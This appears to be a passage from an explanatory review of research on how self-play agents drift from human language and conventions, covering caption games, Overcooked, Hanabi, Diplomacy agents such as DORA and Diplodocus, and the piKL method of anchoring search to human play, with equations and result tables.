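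It's less clear that seeded iterated learning improved the meaning. Given the English caption, an image model picked the right picture out of 20 in 21.9% of cases before the game and 21.7% afterwards, even though the captions became more probable as English. Lu and colleagues' appendix also reports a human evaluation with 22 participants, although Brandizzi's review states that there was none. Participants who could see the French preferred the new captions to the original model's 60% of the time, while those who saw only the English preferred the original model's 59% of the time. These preferences leaned the opposite way from the automatic measures, but neither was statistically significant, so the experiment can't settle whether the measures or the people were right.

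*Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same team, reports another weakness in seeded iterated learning. The paper measures the probability the agents assign to human translations and the probability a language model assigns to the agents' translations. These correspond roughly to the two directions of KL divergence, D(human‖agent) and D(agent‖human). Agents trained with seeded iterated learning produced plausible English but assigned low probability to much of what people wrote.

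Supervised self-play did best on the human sentences, but its English suddenly collapsed after about 150,000 steps. At the same point, the updates from the reward and the human data began to push the model in opposite directions. Weighting the human data more heavily only delayed the collapse. The combined method trains the teacher on both reward and human data, while the student speaker only imitates the teacher. It avoided the collapse and ended with the highest English score of the methods tested.

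Lu and colleagues also tested a KL penalty in the same direction as piKL's, with a language model trained on captions as the anchor. It did worse than no penalty in both English and German. They attribute this to the part of the penalty that rewards randomness. The anchor also had no access to the French sentence, so unlike an imitation policy trained on human translations, it could keep the agent close to English in general but not to a correct translation.

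### One listener for several tasks

Jacob and colleagues kept the reward the same but added a second speaker to their two-button game. The second speaker's task has the opposite rules, so a picture that calls for red in one task calls for blue in the other. If both speakers start with the same habits, their effects on the listener cancel at first. Meanwhile, each speaker adapts to the listener. If "push red" gets the red button pressed more than half the time, both speakers learn to send it when their own task calls for red, which strengthens the listener's tendency to interpret the message as English. A listener that starts out right more than half the time therefore never drifts into the swapped code, however poor the speakers are at first.

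A fully swapped code would still earn full reward if all three agents adopted it. Sharing a listener only keeps training from reaching that code, and the proof covers agents with one adjustable parameter each.

The effect was weaker in MiniRTS, which has a far larger range of actions. The commander chose from 500 instructions that people had written, so the wording couldn't drift, but the listener could still change how it responded to them. After long training on one set of rules, a pair won 87% of its games against scripted opponents. The same listener won 59% when it took orders from a commander trained only to imitate people. A listener trained on three sets of rules won 91% with its training partner and 67% with the imitating commander. Some of each drop comes from the imitating commander's weaker strategy, so the gap overstates the drift.

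A more direct check was to count how often the listener trained a different unit from the one named in the command. The mismatch probabilities for each unit type added up to 2.98 with one set of rules and 1.98 with three. Even the lower total is about the same as getting every order wrong for two unit types.

### Human sentences with private meanings

Lazaridou and colleagues also kept the wording human, and they tested the result on people. The speaker in their two-picture game starts as a captioning model, which sees only the picture it describes and not the similar one beside it. They froze the model, drew 20 captions from it and used reward only to learn which caption to send. The best version scores each one by:

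p(target | caption, both pictures) × p(caption | target)

The first factor is the speaker's learned estimate of how a listener would respond, and the second comes from the frozen model. Lazaridou and colleagues compared this reranker with speakers whose language the reward could change. They collected 400 human judgments for each, on a task where random guessing is right half the time.

| Speaker | Success with its own listener | Success with people |
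|---|---|---|
| Code invented from scratch | 98% | 50% |
| Captioning model, unchanged | 77% | 78% |
| Captioning model trained on reward | 82% | 62% |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |
| Reranker | 83% | 86% |

The speaker that did best with its own listener was useless to people. Training the captioning model on reward also made its captions less useful to people, even with a KL penalty that removed most of the ungrammatical output. The reranker was the only one of these speakers whose gains from reward carried over to people. Its captions were less fluent than those of the unchanged captioning model, judging by their probability under a language model.

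Reranking works only if the frozen model produces at least one suitable sentence to choose. Lazaridou and colleagues expected it to do poorly with a general language model such as GPT-2, because the model's sentences might have little to do with the pictures.

The most telling experiment ruled out bad English by letting the speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the target picture, so every message was fluent and true. When reward trained only the part that chose the caption, the speaker's own listener succeeded 88% of the time and people 92%. When reward could also change how the speaker processed images, the figures were 92% and 90%. When it could change this in both agents, they were 96% and 88%. As the agents got more freedom to adapt to each other, they did better together, but the speaker did worse with people. The caption "Mike has a hat" came from this experiment.

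No test of the text alone would have caught the problem, because a caption that a person wrote about the picture passes grammar checks, language-model scoring and comparison with the picture. Testing with people is best, but a listener trained only on human captions and then frozen also predicted human success well. When this listener provided the reward, the KL-penalized speaker's success with people rose from 69% to 75%, while the reranker's rose only from 86% to 87%.

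*Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) notes that most research on invented languages doesn't check whether agents that coordinate successfully interpret messages in the same way. *GlossoGen* (2026) documents that language also changes among large language models that are purely cooperating. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), models that can process images played a similar picture game and often understood the resulting descriptions better than people did.

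## Why does self-play fail with human partners even when no words are exchanged?

Agents can drift in how they act as well as in how they talk, because actions also depend on convention. Suppose the two drivers on a narrow road each score 1 if both keep left or both keep right, and 0 if they crash. If an agent's copy keeps left with probability p, the agent scores p on average by keeping left and 1 − p by keeping right. If the copy favors one side even slightly, the agent scores higher by choosing that side too, so self-play strengthens the preference until both copies always choose the same side, which may not be the one people use.

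*Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) shows this failure in a simulation. Ten agents moved around a grid, earning 1 point for each goal they reached and losing 5 for each collision with another agent. Over 20 separate training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent moved into a group with the opposite habit earned less than it had in its original group.

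Twenty observations of the new group, two for each driver, were enough to prevent this. Lerer and Peysakhovich added a term to self-play that rewards the agent for giving the observed actions a high probability. The observations showed which side the others used, and the agent could learn the rest through self-play. Twenty would be far too few to learn driving by imitation alone. All the drivers were trained agents, so the experiment did not test how well the method works with people.

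### Cooking with a human partner

Carroll and colleagues did test people, using a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen and try to deliver as many soups as they can, earning 20 points for each. To make a soup, they put three onions in a pot, wait for it to cook and put it in a dish.

For each of five kitchens, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between pairs of people and trained two imitation policies on separate halves of the data. One served as a practice partner for a reinforcement learning agent, and the other stood in for a human during testing. Agents trained by self-play scored very well with copies of themselves, but when paired with the stand-in they struggled to match even a plain imitation policy. The agent that practiced with an imitation policy did much better.

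The self-play agents' habits explain much of the gap. In a kitchen with two pots, they used only the top one. When a person started filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their play usually relied on everyone moving in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

Carroll and colleagues then paired 60 people with the agents. The agent trained with an imitation policy scored higher than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learned to work around the self-play agents. For example, one agent kept trying to deliver soup by a route that a person standing in the corner would block, and people could learn to stay out of that corner. The imitation policy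 used as a partner in simulation couldn't adapt like this, so the simulation may have overstated how badly the self-play agents would do with people.

The imitation policy may have helped because it was unpredictable, not because it was human-like. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since agents trained with a varied population of other agents had the same problems as those trained by self-play. But they suggested that an agent trained on many kitchens might have to learn more general habits, closer to those of people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) supports this idea. Methods that trained on a single kitchen, including self-play, failed on 100 new ones. A method that varied both the kitchens and the partners did better on the new kitchens and coordinated better with people in a 73-person study. Its practice partners were self-play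 agents, so variety can make up for at least some of the missing human data.

Practice with an imitation policy also has limits. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that the agents Carroll and colleagues released, including the one trained with a human model, can stall even in the simplest kitchen when a person leaves plates on several counters. A stalled agent may stand in a corner, or keep picking up the same onion and putting it down.

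### Managing without human data

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. They try to stack cards in order in each of five colors, for a maximum of 25 points, and the game ends after three mistakes. A player can spend a turn giving a hint, such as pointing out all of a partner's red cards. Hints are scarce, so good players read more into them than their literal meaning. Self-play agents do this too, but with conventions that no person would guess. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play.

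In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained 12 Hanabi agents separately with the same self-play method, varying the networks and random starting points. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with each other. For one agent, a certain color hint meant "discard your first card", but a partner from another run took it to mean "play your second card".

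Other-play is a remedy that makes arbitrary conventions useless during training. In the game used to explain it, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 point, and the other pays 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine levers that pay 1, but strangers can't know which, so they match only one time in nine and average 0.11 points. The best choice is the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

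Other-play finds such choices by maximizing:

the average, over every relabeling φ, of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

J is the team's expected score, π₁ and π₂ are the partners' policies, and φ relabels the game without changing its rules. In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colors separately for each player. One player's red might be the other's blue, so a code based on "red" no longer worked, but players could still use a hint literally to identify cards of one color.

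Other-play raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Adding a training task in which agents predicted which of their cards were playable raised it to 22.07. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with the best of these agents and one with a leading self-play agent. People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and lost all three lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all three lives in 85% of games.

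The self-play agent in this comparison averaged 20.99 points with versions of itself that differed only in random seed. Agents can therefore coordinate with separately trained partners and still confuse people.

Other-play requires researchers to specify the game's symmetries in advance, and Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) note in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* that finding them is computationally hard. A more basic limit is that other-play has no basis for choosing between symmetrical options. In the driving game, left and right are perfectly symmetrical, so it can do no better than match its partner half the time. A person can learn which side to use by watching a few cars go by.

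A good score doesn't guarantee that people like an agent as a partner. Siu, Peña and colleagues examined this in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021). According to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021), rule-based agents, which programmers design around human conventions, had fallen slightly behind the best learned agents, but people still considered them better teammates. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) partly reversed this result. In that study, 241 people rated Hanabi agents without knowing which was which, and some of the highest ratings went to agents trained with off-belief learning, a method that discourages reading hidden conventions into a partner's moves. The ratings did not simply follow the agents' scores with separately trained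 partners.

### Coordinating through orders in Diplomacy

Diplomacy adds competition to the coordination problem. Seven players, each controlling a European power, fight over a map of 75 provinces, 34 of which have supply centers. Each player starts with three or four centers and the same number of units. A player wins by controlling 18 centers. Every year, players gain or lose units to match the number of centers they hold.

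Each turn, all players secretly write orders for their units and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighboring province, support another unit, or, if it is a fleet, convoy an army across water. A unit attacking alone can't usually dislodge a defender, so most advances need support, which can come from another player's units. For example, an army in Marseille can support an army moving from Paris to Burgundy. The support is wasted if the army in Paris goes somewhere else.

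When two allies in no-press Diplomacy both have units next to an enemy, either can attack while the other supports, but both must choose the same arrangement. They can't discuss it, so they signal through their orders. A player can propose an alliance by supporting a neighbor's unit, and some propose a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland.

If the survivors agree to a draw, a common scoring rule gives each player the square of their center count divided by the sum of all players' squared counts. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh, or 14.3%.

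Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *No Press Diplomacy*, trained an imitation policy called DipNet on more than 150,000 human games, then trained it further by self-play. To see how this affected cooperation, they counted how often players supported another power's units and how often that support was needed for success.

After self-play, the share of support orders that went to other powers rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, but the share of those orders that were effective fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. Together, these changes mean that effective foreign supports fell from about 7.5 to 4.8 per 1,000 support orders. For people playing without messages, the figure is about 11.

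The self-play and imitation agents had similar ratings in a mixed tournament, which gave little sign that cooperation had deteriorated. A single self-play agent among six imitation agents won 14.0% of games, while a single imitation agent among six self-play agents won 6.2%.

### DORA

Bakhtin and colleagues (2021) went further and trained an agent called DORA with no human data at all. The main difficulty is the number of choices. A unit has 26 valid orders on average, and a player with many units can have more than 10^20 possible combinations on a turn. DORA narrows these down and learns from games between its copies as follows:

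1. A policy network proposes up to 50 promising sets of orders for each player.
2. A value network estimates each player's prospects in the positions that different combinations would lead to.
3. An algorithm called regret matching looks for an equilibrium of this one-turn game. It repeatedly shifts probability toward orders that would have done better against the other players' choices.
4. The copies play according to this equilibrium, with occasional random choices from the proposed orders.
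5. Training moves the policy network toward the equilibrium's probabilities and the value network toward the value of the resulting positions.

The target for the value of a position is:

r + γ × the sum, over every combination of orders a, of σ(a) × V(the position after a)

Here r is any immediate reward, γ discounts later rewards, σ(a) is the equilibrium probability of combination a, and V is the value network's current estimate. DORA also tries changing the orders of neighboring units to find good orders that the policy network misses, and keeps changes that would improve on the equilibrium.

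Bakhtin and colleagues first tested DORA on a two-player version of the game, France against Austria, which has the same map and rules. An idealized form of the method provably converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Five of the variant's top players, including the highest ranked, could practice against DORA as much as they liked before playing 26 official games. DORA won all 13 games as Austria and averaged 73% as France, considered the harder side. Its overall average was 78% after a correction for luck.

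DORA was still highly exploitable. When Bakhtin and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy, the adversary won 90.5% of the time. But the human players did not find a reliable way to win, even with unlimited practice.

In the seven-player game, one agent played against six copies of another. SearchBot, by Gray and colleagues, looks for a one-turn equilibrium as DORA does, but uses networks trained on human games. DNVI-NPU is a variant of DORA that starts from human data. The table gives average scores, where an equal share is 14.3%.

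| Agents A and B | One A among six B | One B among six A |
|---|---|---|
| DORA and DipNet | 22.8% | 0.0% |
| DORA and SearchBot | 11.0% | 1.1% |
| DORA and a second DORA | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| DNVI-NPU and SearchBot | 36.3% | 0.5% |
| DNVI-NPU and DORA | 3.2% | 2.2% |

A lone SearchBot scored almost nothing among six DORAs, while a lone DORA scored slightly less than an equal share among six SearchBots, so neither agent is simply stronger than the other. DORA beat the weaker DipNet agents, although SearchBot scored 49.4% against the same opponents.

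The second DORA gives the clearest evidence that conventions cause the failure. The same method produced both versions from different random seeds, yet each did badly when playing against six copies of the other. Seven-player Diplomacy seems to have several equilibria, as the driving game does, and different runs of self-play seem to settle on different ones.

DORA later averaged 13% in a tournament with people. Three experts reviewed some of those games for Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) without knowing which agent they were watching. One wrote that DORA attacked too many players at once without considering that they would turn against it. Another wrote that it didn't seem to account for vindictiveness.

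### Starting from human play

An obvious solution is to start with a human convention and let self-play improve on it. Bakhtin and colleagues tried this in 2021 with DNVI, which uses DORA's method but starts with networks trained on human games. In the DNVI-NPU version, they also kept the human-trained policy network fixed and used it to propose orders during training games. A separate policy network learned from the results, but the agent used it only after training.

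Human data made a large difference. DNVI-NPU scored 36.3% against six SearchBots after 50,000 training updates. But further self-play made it worse against human-like opponents. After 300,000 updates, its score against six SearchBots had fallen to 28.4%, and its score against six DipNets had fallen from 45.6% to 35.9%. DNVI, which let the changing policy propose orders during training, scored only 18.6% against SearchBots after 300,000 updates.

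Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) tracked how well DORA and DNVI predicted moves in about 630 human games and found that both agents' moves diverged from human play as training continued. In their work on KL-regularized search, Jacob and colleagues measured how often an agent's most probable order for a unit was the one a person had chosen. DORA matched 29.1% of human orders. DNVI-NPU, which used human proposals throughout training, matched 37.8%, so it was also a poor model of people.

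Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that starting from observed behavior can help self-play reach the right convention. Their theorem covers two-player games in which a player gains more from following a convention the more consistently the partner follows it. It does not apply to Diplomacy, which has seven players who often gain by breaking an alliance.

Starting from human play also affects only where training begins. In DNVI, each update moves the policy toward an equilibrium among its current copies. If the copies stop responding to a signal that humans use, sending it no longer helps the sender, and training makes it even rarer. DNVI's training objective has no term that pulls the policy back toward human play, whereas piKL adds one to the reward.

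## How does piKL keep a planner close to human play?

Jacob and colleagues introduced piKL in their paper on KL-regularized search. Before each move, piKL looks ahead for actions that score well after subtracting a penalty for departing from the anchor policy. It also models the other players as facing the same penalty.

piKL is meant to combine the strengths of imitation and self-play. Imitation policies predict people well but often play worse than the people they copy. Maia1900, a network that imitates chess players rated 1900 to 1999, plays hundreds of rating points below them except in very fast games. Programs trained by self-play play well but predict people poorly. Three versions of the Go program KataGo matched only 35% to 43% of professionals' moves, compared with 57.8% for an imitation network.

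### Reward minus a penalty

Each player in piKL tries to maximize:

U(π) = expected reward of π − λ × D(π‖τ)

Here π is the player's policy, τ is the anchor policy and λ is the anchor strength. Suppose the other players' policies are fixed, so that each action a has a known expected reward, Q(a). The objective is then:

U(π) = the sum, over every action a, of π(a) × [ Q(a) − λ × ln( π(a) / τ(a) ) ]

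At the best policy, moving a little probability from one action to another can't raise U. This means that Q(a) − λ × ln( π(a) / τ(a) ) must have the same value for every action. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(a) gives:

π(a) = τ(a) × exp( Q(a) / λ ) / Z

The planner starts with the human probabilities, multiplies each by a factor that grows with the action's reward, and divides by Z so that they add up to 1. If one action's reward is λ higher than another's, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of about 2.7. If the difference is 5λ, the factor is about 148. An action with zero probability under the anchor policy stays at zero, however high its reward.

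### An example with three moves

Suppose a player has three moves. Move A is worth 0.50, but people choose it only 1% of the time. Move B is worth 0.45, and people choose it 60% of the time. Move C is a mistake worth 0.10, and people choose it 39% of the time.

| Policy | Move A | Move B | Move C | Average reward | D(π‖τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human play (τ) | 1% | 60% | 39% | 0.31 | 0 |
| λ = 10 | 1.0% | 60.8% | 38.2% | 0.32 | 0.0001 |
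| λ = 0.1 | 2.6% | 95.5% | 1.9% | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| λ = 0.01 | 71.2% | 28.8% | 0.0% | 0.49 | 2.83 |

At λ = 10, no difference in reward is large enough to matter, so the policy is almost the same as human play. At λ = 0.1, the planner nearly stops making the mistake but still prefers B to A, because A's advantage of 0.05 is only half of λ. At λ = 0.01, the same advantage is five times λ, which is enough to overcome the human preference of 60 to 1 for B. The two moves are equally likely when λ is about 0.012.

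Most of the gain in reward comes from dropping the mistake, which makes play only a little less human-like. Going from human play to λ = 0.1 adds 0.13 points, with a divergence of 0.41. Lowering λ further to 0.01 adds only another 0.04 points and raises the divergence by 2.4.

The opposite divergence, D(human‖agent), is about 14 at λ = 0.01, because the planner almost never makes a move that people make 39% of the time.

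λ has the same units as reward, so its size means little without knowing the game. In Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, Jacob and colleagues matched the human-likeness of imitation with λ = 0.1. In Hanabi, where a perfect score is 25, they needed a λ of about 10.

### Planning for several players at once

In a game where everyone moves at the same time, Q(a) depends on what the others do, and their choices depend in turn on what they expect from the player. Jacob and colleagues handle this by adding the anchor to hedge, an existing algorithm similar to the regret matching that DORA uses. On each turn of Diplomacy, their agent works as follows:

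1. An imitation policy proposes up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
2. The algorithm calculates a policy for each player over those sets, using the formula below.
3. It draws one set of orders for each player from these policies.
4. For each player, it estimates what every proposed set would have earned against the orders drawn for the others. The estimates come from a value network based on human games.
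5. It adds the results to each set's running average and returns to step 2.
6. After 512 rounds, it averages each player's policies over all the rounds and draws the agent's actual orders from the agent's average.

Bakhtin and colleagues (2022) give the formula for step 2 in a simple form:

π(a) is proportional to exp( ( Q(a) + λ × ln τ(a) ) / ( κ + λ ) )

Q(a) is now the running average, and κ shrinks as the rounds go on. A large κ keeps the early policies close to even, so the algorithm doesn't settle on an action after only a few rounds. As κ approaches zero, the formula becomes τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ), as in the example. If λ is zero, the anchor has no effect and the formula is ordinary hedge.

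If the anchor policy gives every action the same probability, piKL reduces to a model from economics called quantal response equilibrium. In that model, people make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff. An anchor based on human play adds information about which mistakes and habits are common.

Step 1 also keeps play human-like, even without the penalty (λ = 0), because the planner can only choose orders that the imitation policy proposed.

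### How the anchor selects a convention

The anchor can rule out a convention that people rarely follow. Take the two drivers on a narrow road, who each score 1 for passing safely and 0 for a crash. Suppose people keep right 95% of the time, and both drivers use piKL with this anchor. At λ = 0.2, the formula has only one solution, in which both drivers keep right more than 99.9% of the time, so they can no longer settle on keeping left.

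At λ = 0.1, another solution has both drivers keeping left more than 99.9% of the time, because each expects the other to keep left and avoiding a crash outweighs the penalty for unusual behavior. The anchor therefore rules out a foreign convention only if λ is large enough relative to what players gain by matching each other. With a smaller λ, the result depends on where the calculation starts. piKL's first round is biased toward the anchor, which favors the human convention, but this bias weakens as λ shrinks.

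Another way to use the penalty is to start with a large λ and lower it gradually. *Convex Markov Games* (2024) does this for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both do better if they cooperate. The anchor came from experiments with people. The final policy earned each player 0.48, compared with 0.46 for the human policy, and neither player could gain more than about 0.0001 by switching policies. Against the human policy, a player could gain 0.47 by switching. In this game, at least, anchoring to human play led the algorithm to a nearby equilibrium that was much more stable than human play.

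### A limit on the distance from the anchor

Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL's average policy stays within a certain distance of the anchor policy. After T rounds:

D(average π‖τ) ≤ ( R/T + M ) / λ

M is an upper bound on the player's rewards, measured from the lowest possible reward. R is the player's regret, which is how much more it would have scored on the penalized objective if it had used the best single policy in every round. If κ is set suitably, regret grows much more slowly than the number of rounds, so R/T approaches zero and the limit approaches M/λ. This holds in games with any number of players, whatever the other players do.

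A player could always use the anchor policy and incur no penalty. In the long run, piKL does at least as well on the penalized objective as the anchor policy would, so extra reward must offset any penalty it incurs, and that extra reward can't be more than M.

The theorem's limit on divergence is loose at the settings that produce strong play. In the three-move example, if rewards can range from 0 to 1, the theorem allows a divergence of up to 10 at λ = 0.1 and up to 1,000 at λ = 0.001. The largest possible divergence over those three moves is 4.6, which comes from always choosing move A, so the limit rules nothing out at either setting. The actual divergence at λ = 0.1 is 0.41. Experiments are needed to show whether a strong piKL agent still plays like a person.

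The theorem is also about distance from the anchor policy, which is only a model of how people play. A separate theorem, for two-player zero-sum games, bounds how exploitable the resulting policies can be.

### Search in chess and Go

Chess and Go programs already used something close to piKL's penalty, although their designers had not planned it that way. Their usual method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores possible continuations one at a time. In each position, it tries the move with the highest value of:

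Q(a) + c × τ(a) × √N / ( n(a) + 1 )

N is the number of times the search has tried any move in this position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried move a, and c is a constant. The second term favors moves that have a high probability under τ but that the search has rarely tried. After the search, the program chooses a move at random, with probability proportional to n(a).

*Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization* (Grill et al., 2020) shows that these proportions approximate the policy that maximizes reward minus λ × D(τ‖π). λ is roughly c/√N, so the pull toward τ weakens as the search gets longer. Programs like AlphaZero learn τ from self-play. If τ is learned from human games instead, the same search keeps the program close to human play.

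This penalty reverses the direction of piKL's KL divergence, so it gives more protection to common human moves. At λ = 0.1, the three moves in the example would get 5%, 86% and 9%, compared with 2.6%, 95.5% and 1.9% under piKL. Jacob and colleagues chose piKL's direction mainly because it simplified the theory and programming, and they did not find the penalty's exact form critical.

Researchers tested piKL by adding a 50-step search to the chess network Maia1900 and to a Go network trained on about 73,000 professional games. The table shows how often the most likely move matched the one a person had played, and how often the version with search beat the version without it. A smaller c means a weaker pull toward human play.

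| c | Chess moves predicted | Chess win rate | Go moves predicted | Go win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Lowering c to 2 makes the programs both stronger and more human-like. Below 2, they keep getting stronger but predict human play less accurately. Earlier researchers had found that search made predictions of human chess moves worse, but they had used a standard chess engine's settings.

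Moving away from a model of human play can bring a program closer to people, probably because people plan ahead and a network that picks a move without looking ahead misses some of what they find. Search improved predictions more for stronger players and in slower games, which supports this explanation. The gain was 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100 and 1.1 points for those rated around 1900. For the stronger group, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move.

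Jacob and colleagues also measured cross-entropy, which falls by the same amount as D(human‖agent) when a model gets closer to human play. For Maia1900 it fell from 1.440 to 1.418, so the whole distribution of moves, not only the most likely one, became slightly more human-like. The agents were compared with recorded games and other programs, but none played against people.

In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested the approach with people. Their program, Allie, learned from 91 million online games to predict moves, resignations and how long a person would think. It searches longer in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. Across 7,483 games with 2,412 players of widely varying ability, Allie's strength differed from its opponents' by an average of 49 rating points, a gap at which the stronger side is expected to score about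 57%.

### Diplomacy and Hanabi

Diplomacy, unlike chess, involves coordinating alliances. To test piKL there, Jacob and colleagues played one piKL agent against six copies of the imitation policy, for 700 games at each setting. They also ran games in which all seven players were drawn at random from a pool of eight agents, some imitation policies and some based on search. In both tests, an equal share for each of the seven players is 14.3%.

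| λ | Score against six imitation agents | Score in the mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.1% | 15.6% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% | 29.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% | 32.9% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% | 31.8% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% | 31.9% |
| 0 (ordinary hedge) | 46.5% | 31.7% |

At λ = 0.1, the agent predicted people's orders in 226 unseen games as accurately as the imitation policy did, and Jacob and colleagues report that it scored 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001, it predicted people less accurately than the imitation policy, but it scored higher than search without an anchor and its prediction accuracy was about 6% higher. A weak pull toward human play therefore made the agent stronger. Unlike in chess and Go, search did not clearly improve on imitation at predicting people.

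The most plausible reason for the higher score is that the anchor improves the agent's predictions of the other players. Ordinary hedge plans as if all seven players sought only reward, but an imitation agent doesn't, so some of the plans depend on responses that agent never makes.

The test against six imitation agents makes this advantage look larger than it would usually be, because the opponents were copies of the anchor policy, and no agent will have such an accurate model of real people. In the mixed pool, the agent with λ = 0.001 scored 32.9% and the next best, which searched without an anchor, scored 31.3%. Each figure has a standard error of 0.7 points, so the lead could be due to chance. The agent with λ = 0.1, the most human-like of the piKL agents, scored only slightly more than an equal share in the same pool.

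It is easier to see in Hanabi how the anchor helps partners coordinate. Jacob and colleagues trained an imitation policy on 235,954 two-player games from an online platform. Their planner estimates Q(a) by simulating the rest of the game many times, assuming both players follow the imitation policy from then on. It then chooses each action with probability proportional to τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

The imitation policy predicted 63.6% of human moves but averaged only 8.8 points when playing with a copy of itself, often because its blunders ended the game with no points. With λ = 2, the planner still predicted 62.4% of human moves, and two copies averaged 21.6 points. The planner avoided most of the blunders while keeping the human signaling conventions. With λ = 0, it predicted 25.3% of human moves.

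When both players use the planner, each wrongly assumes the other follows the imitation policy. With λ = 0, this made two planners score slightly worse than one planner with an imitation partner (20.2 points compared with 20.6). With λ = 0.5, two planners did better than one (23.1 points compared with 21.2). The penalty kept each player close enough to human play that the other's assumption stayed roughly true, so both could correct mistakes without confusing each other.

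piKL depends on a good anchor policy. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which builds on piKL to play Hanabi, gives the large amount of human data needed for the anchor as its main limitation.

### A different λ for each purpose

With a single λ, the agent has to play the way it expects others to play. A large λ gives good predictions of people but weak moves. Lowering λ strengthens the moves, but the agent then assumes that everyone else is equally focused on reward. Bakhtin and colleagues removed this restriction in 2022 with distributional lambda piKL (DiL-piKL).

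In each round of planning, DiL-piKL draws a random λ for each player and uses it to calculate that player's policy. On most turns of Diplomacy, λ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001. The agent therefore plans for a mix of conventional players and determined optimizers without knowing which is which. After planning, it chooses its own orders using λ = 0.0001.

The agent's own λ is also random during planning, because the other players don't know what kind of player it is. They respond to what someone in its position might do, and the agent then plays as well as it can against those responses. On the first turn, the agent plans with larger values of λ, between 0.01 and about 0.3, and plays with λ = 0.01. This gives it a wider range of openings, closer to the ones people use.

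In the three-move example, the agent averages over the four values of λ and predicts that another player would choose move A 68% of the time, B 31% and C 0.5%. With λ = 0.01 alone, the predicted chance of C would be practically zero, so the agent would not allow for a mistake that people often make. For its own move, the agent uses λ = 0.0001 and would choose A practically every time.

The methods differ in what they assume about the other players and in how the agent itself plays:

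| Method | λ assumed for others | λ for the agent's own play |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None needed | Infinite |
| Best response to imitation | Infinite | 0 |
| Search without an anchor | 0 | 0 |
| piKL | One fixed value | The same value |
| DiL-piKL | A range of values | A low value |

DiL-piKL differs from imitation because the agent searches for good moves and will choose an unusual one if its expected value is high enough. It is closer to a best response to imitation, since both try to do well against people rather than copy them, but the two differ in how much they rely on people's mistakes.

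An agent that plays a best response to the imitation policy would expect move C 39% of the time, however bad the move was for the player who made it. Imitation policies tend to play worse than the people they learned from, so the agent would learn to set traps that work on the model and fail on a person who looks one move ahead. In DiL-piKL, the other players also respond to reward, so the agent expects them to make serious mistakes less often. Bakhtin and colleagues give this as one reason why their agents did better than one trained as a best response to imitation.

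Bakhtin and colleagues found that DiL-piKL made an agent much stronger only when they also used it in self-play to train the agent's policy and value networks. With networks that had learned only from human games, DiL-piKL scored hardly any better than ordinary hedge against a population of other agents.

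## Do agents anchored to human play do better with people?

Agents that learned from human data have usually done better with people, or with recordings and models of them, than agents trained by plain self-play. There is less evidence that an anchor works better than other ways of using the same data. Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL in self-play to train Diplodocus, which they tested in a no-press Diplomacy tournament with people in 2022. Other tests of human-anchored agents have used Hanabi and simulated driving.

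### Keeping the anchor in self-play

Like DORA, Diplodocus learns through self-play. The main difference is that DiL-piKL replaces regret matching as the planner, so all seven copies of the agent lose reward for departing from human play. The networks also start from human data instead of random values. The anchor, which stays fixed throughout training, is an imitation policy trained on about 46,000 online games, using only orders from the higher-rated half of players.

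DNVI also started from human data, but it had no anchor to keep it close to human play. Diplodocus loses some reward if it drops a human signal, even when the other copies have stopped responding to it, because the anchor policy still assigns that signal the same probability.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions of Diplodocus. Diplodocus-Low learned from games in which each player's λ was either 0.0001 or 0.1, and Diplodocus-High from games in which it was either 0.01 or 0.1. The names refer only to the training, since both versions use the same λ settings in matches.

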